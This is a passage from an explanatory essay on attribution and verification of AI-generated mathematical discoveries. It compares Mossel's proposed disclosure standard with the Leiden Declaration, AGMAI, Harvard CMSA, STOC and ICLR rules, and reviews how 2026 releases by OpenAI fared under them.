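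Mossel argues that as long as companies keep the relevant records secret, nobody could disprove the claim that a model reasoned its way to a result, so the claim fails Karl Popper's test for a scientific statement. Mossel points to AI results that looked less impressive after outsiders examined them. DeepMind's AlphaTensor reportedly discovered new ways to multiply matrices in 2022, but Kauers and Moosbauer showed that standard search methods could find some of them. In 2023 a study credited the AI system GNoME with 2.2 million new crystal structures, and specialists replied that many were unstable or trivial variations of known compounds.

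Neither example involves copying, but both support the point that a new result can be weak evidence of ability if an ordinary method would also have found it. Even a complete account of an idea's origin would not settle whether an ordinary method would have found it.

### Four things to publish

Mossel would accept an AI system's discovery as scientifically valid only if the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model, and the full transcript of prompts and responses were all public. A proof that passes Lean's checks is valid regardless of what found it, so this standard makes most sense for the claim that a model discovered the proof.

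With the training code and the data, others could retrain the model without a particular paper and see whether it still produced the idea. Publishing the code would take almost no computing but would reveal the company's methods to its competitors. Each paper tested would require as much computing as training the original model did. Training also involves chance, so if the retrained model didn't produce the idea, the failure might be due to chance rather than the missing paper. Without the data, the code would reveal very little about any one idea.

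Searchable training data would show only whether the model could have been trained on text containing the idea. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, it might show whether Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts were in the data. But finding a text would not prove that the model used it, and a search can miss an idea expressed in different words. Publishing all the data would also expose users' conversations and reproduce books that the company has no right to reprint. The company could instead run searches for outsiders and report only whether a match exists and the date of the matching text, though outsiders would have to trust that the index was complete.

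Some developers already publish this material. Mossel cites IBM's Granite models, which are public along with their data and training procedure. OLMo's training data is also public. None of the disputed discoveries came from an open model like these.

Access to the model would let others repeat the work. Companies update their models so often that even the original team may be unable to rerun an experiment, as Mossel notes. With a fixed copy, researchers could run removal tests, though if an idea survived them, the model might have either remembered it or worked it out afresh. Publishing the weights would give away the company's main product, and nobody could recall them if they turned out to be dangerous. Keeping the old version running for reviewers would provide most of the same benefits at much lower risk.

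The transcript would show what people contributed. It has to cover every conversation that led to the result, because many chatbots carry summaries from one chat into the next, and a researcher may have supplied the key idea weeks earlier. One person can keep this record with little effort. MIT's *AI use* tells student researchers to keep a logbook of their prompts as part of their research notebook. Nobody could read the whole transcript of a group of 10,000 agents, like the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but people could search it. An idea that came from the weights would appear there with nothing before it to explain it, as it would in the logs of a single agent.

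The transcript would probably have been the most useful record in the disputes of 2026, although Mossel considers the training data perhaps the most important of the four and the transcript the easiest to control for. Prompts, logs or chains of thought would help with the Mellin transform, Navier–Stokes, the elliptic curves and the CRISPR-like system. Training data would help mainly where someone suspects that private material reached the model, as with Thom's chats and the Navier–Stokes drafts.

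The standard, read strictly, is also unfair to most researchers. A mathematician who makes a discovery with a commercial model can publish the transcript but has no access to the other three items. The discovery would fail Mossel's test because the company chose not to release them.

Outsiders can run some tests without any of these records. Mossel describes an experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues in which models' scores fell sharply when the names or numbers in school mathematics problems were changed, as you would expect if the models had partly memorised the answers. Mossel also suggests comparing how well a model answers questions about older knowledge and about newly derived results. A large gap would suggest recall if the two sets of questions were equally hard, but matching their difficulty is not easy. Such tests can show a model's general habits but can't establish how it reached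 a particular proof.

### Three rules that ask for three different sources

Mathematicians have written most of the recent rules that mention ideas. The first was the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a September 2025 conference and which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. The declaration says that because automated tools are bad at attributing ideas, authors have an obligation to make a "proactive effort to find and credit the sources that made a new result possible." It recommends that authors who cannot give a satisfactory attribution say so in the paper.

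The second set of rules is for companies. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about joining an advisory board, but they instead formed an independent, unpaid group of nine, according to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies from the mathematical community. It says companies should thoroughly search the literature for ideas related to those in the proofs, and cite the papers that first introduced them even if the model discovered the ideas independently.

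Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard that October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that the profession move away from primarily valuing the first demonstration of a result, particularly when AI tools can produce the argument with relatively little work. A paper that uses a result should cite the references most helpful to the reader.

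These three rules call for citing different sources. The sources that "made a new result possible" are causal sources, the papers that first introduced an idea are first sources, and the most helpful reference may be neither. Suppose a model learned the Mellin transform identity from a textbook and then applied it to Cohn and Elkies's functions without drawing on Cohn and Miller's 2016 paper. The Leiden rule would require a paper reporting the result to credit the textbook, if anyone could identify it. AGMAI's rule would require the same paper to cite Cohn and Miller for the application. A later paper that used the result could follow the Harvard rule and cite a good survey.

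AGMAI's rule is the easiest of the three to check. An outsider can compare publication dates without knowing anything about the model, and the company gains nothing by arguing that its model rediscovered the idea. The Leiden rule more accurately describes how an idea depends on earlier work, but it requires authors to trace ideas to their sources, which nobody can currently do for ideas from a model's weights. Its second half, which requires authors to admit when they cannot trace an idea, will probably apply more often than the first.

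The best-known statement of 2026 is a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published in Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The medalists complain that companies announce solutions so quickly that there is no time to isolate the new ideas and cite earlier work, and that this "raises severe attribution and plagiarism questions." The declaration contains no rule about sources. It came out three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

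One of those two responses is by Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who thinks the medallists' objections will seem less convincing over time. Nguyen writes that it may take many mathematicians working together to understand what an AI system produces, as it sometimes does with human work. Those mathematicians could presumably trace the sources too. AGMAI anticipates this and calls for companies to do the literature search and the rewriting before release. If the models can't yet reach the standard expected of mathematicians, AGMAI says the companies should do what they can and help pay for the rest.

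### Rules about understanding, disclosure and references

Other rules cover things that are easier to check. Under the Leiden Declaration, authors should include a section that discloses the tools they used. Mossel's own paper has a footnote disclosing the use of Claude and Gemini in writing it. The footnote is honest and useful, but readers can't tell from it whether any of the ideas came from those models.

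STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission to its 2027 meeting to include a video of an author explaining the work. The program committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A video is decent evidence that the author understands the argument, but someone could explain Smith's forgotten argument of 1975 well and still believe it was new. The conference also makes submissions public, with the authors' names. This may do more for attribution, because people who recognise their own ideas can object early.

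Penalties for fabricated references are the simplest to apply, because an editor can usually establish that a work doesn't exist by searching catalogues. The organisers of ICLR 2026, the machine-learning conference, announced in November 2025 that they were rejecting papers without a full review if they contained invented references. Such penalties do nothing about a paper whose references are all real but whose main idea belongs to someone it doesn't mention. They could even encourage authors to cite only famous papers, which are safe.

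The table compares the rules.

| Rule | Who has to act | What they have to do | Does it cover ideas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden Declaration | Authors | Look for the sources that made the result possible, and admit it if they cannot find them | Yes |
| AGMAI | AI companies | Cite the papers that first introduced the ideas | Yes |
| Harvard CMSA | Authors | Cite the references that will help readers most | Yes, but not where they began |
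| STOC 2027 | Authors | Explain the work on video | Only whether the author understands them |
| ICLR 2026 | Authors | Leave out invented references | No |

### Authors, reviewers and companies

Under the Leiden Declaration, authors alone are responsible for complete and accurate citations, whatever tools they used. The Harvard report says that when a paper does not clearly divide the roles among its authors, they should collectively understand it in detail and take responsibility for its claims. It adds that neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces this.

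Reviewers have few specific duties concerning origins. The Leiden Declaration asks them to follow publishers' guidelines and to be open about how they used AI. Asking much more of them would be hard, since journal editors are already receiving more AI proofs than they can vet, as Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reports. In a post on the blog aggregator Planet Musings (2026), an anonymous mathematician describes solving so many open problems with GPT Pro in a month that publishing them all would mean ten papers in one semester. The mathematician thought publishing that many would be clearly wrong, and dreaded having to referee a proportionate number of other people's papers.

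The Leiden Declaration is vague about companies. It admits that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions, and calls on collaborations with industry to meet the standards that mathematicians expect of one another. AGMAI is much more specific. It says that for each result, a company should publish the name of the model, the prompts, a chain of thought (which may be a summary), the time taken and the estimated cost, and explain how AI came to be used on that problem. When a company releases many results together, it should also say how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve.

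That covers most of Mossel's transcript but none of the other three items. It would still have answered some of the questions in the Navier–Stokes dispute. The explanation of how AI came to be used would include the rumour that led OpenAI to start, and the prompts would show how far its staff steered the agents. A summarised chain of thought is weaker evidence, because a model may have written the summary and left out the step that matters. AGMAI also strongly encourages companies to release the first drafts, which might show an argument in the notation of the paper it came from.

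AGMAI also wants the results placed in scholarly repositories that no AI company controls and that record later changes. That would prevent unannounced edits to papers, but not to a company's own web pages, such as OpenAI's August announcement.

### Trade secrets, private chats and unknown sources

Companies have reason to withhold training code, data and weights, since they sell these or use them to make what they sell. Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, a mathematics system, in 2024. Jim Portegies, who led the work on the Leiden Declaration, told Scientific American that the company took more than a year to publish the system's methods in a peer-reviewed journal.

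Companies could let trusted outsiders inspect the records without publishing them. Hairer (2026) says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the group's members have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. Outsiders on similar terms could check whether a disputed draft was in the training data and report only the answer.

Inspectors would also need to know that nobody had altered the records. A company could publish a *hash* of its logs on the day it announces a result. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and in practice any change to the file gives a different string. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but it lets an inspector confirm years later that the file is the same. Small research groups could, with little effort, publish hashes of their drafts before typing the drafts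 into a chatbot. This would prove that they had the idea by that date, though it would not give them priority.

Privacy is a harder problem, since a transcript may contain other people's unpublished work. MIT's guidance for students says not to upload non-public material to an AI system without the owner's permission, and notes that ChatGPT users can switch off a setting that lets OpenAI train on their data. Switching it off reduces the chance of a leak, but users cannot confirm that the company respected their choice.

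Some protections for authors would also make origins harder to find. The Leiden Declaration says that nobody should use mathematicians' work as training data without consent, and Mossel suggests a longer delay between depositing a paper and making it public. A model cannot take an idea from a paper it never received, so these measures would stop some uncredited reuse. But the model could still rediscover the idea, and if the paper were not yet public, a literature search would not find the paper.

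The duty to look for unknown sources is the hardest to enforce. If an author misses an obscure paper, an editor can't easily tell whether the author searched badly or hardly searched at all. Authors may also start pasting a stock sentence into every paper to say that attribution was impossible. Editors could enforce a narrower duty to supply a record of the search, with its dates, the terms used and the closest papers found. Editors could easily notice a missing record, and a specialist could see from a poor one which names for the idea the author never tried.

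Careful searching also takes time, but AGMAI asks companies to release significant results as soon as possible. Finding the first source of every idea in hundreds of proofs would take specialists months unless models do most of the work. Tracing the ideas in the hundreds of papers OpenAI released in October would require the same experts as verifying them, and the physicist Matt Strassler, whose post is also in Planet Musings, doubts that the world has enough experts even for the verification.

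Some mathematicians would solve part of this problem by caring less about who came first. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect AI to push the profession away from an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication records, and towards understanding, judgment and communication. A missing citation would then do less damage to a career, but anyone judging what a model can do would still need to know whether it had recalled a proof or devised one, because those are different abilities.

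### Whether any of the rules have worked

The evidence so far is thin, and some of it is discouraging. Disclosure rules did not help expose the invented references at the four supercomputing conferences that Bienz and colleagues examined. According to Miller, OpenAI's August release acknowledged the Leiden Declaration and the importance of scholarly citation, but Miller quickly concluded that the company had done badly at citation. OpenAI corrected its statement that the problems had seen no progress for a decade, but only after mathematicians objected.

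AGMAI's recommendations may have had some effect. On 6 October, a week after they appeared, OpenAI published 722 papers by its internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that, by the company's own count, the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and its results fall into 372 groups. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model produced publishable results on roughly 9% of the problems it attempted. AGMAI had asked for this kind of figure, and outsiders can learn much more about the model's ability from it than from a list of successes. But the total doesn't show how hard the other problems were, and OpenAI might have released it without the recommendations.

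OpenAI did not follow the request AGMAI put first, to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. The Association for Human Mathematics, which mathematicians founded in September, made this its main complaint. AHM (2026) accused OpenAI of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research" and urged mathematicians to stop working with it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising OpenAI described the release as "the beginning, not the completion". AGMAI has no power over any company and can only publish its advice.

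A better test would be to draw a random sample of the 722 papers, have specialists look for earlier versions of the main ideas, and count how many of those the papers cite. Repeating the count on a later release would show whether the citations were improving. The audits already provide a method for finding fabricated references, which someone could use to compare conferences that reject papers for them with similar conferences that don't.
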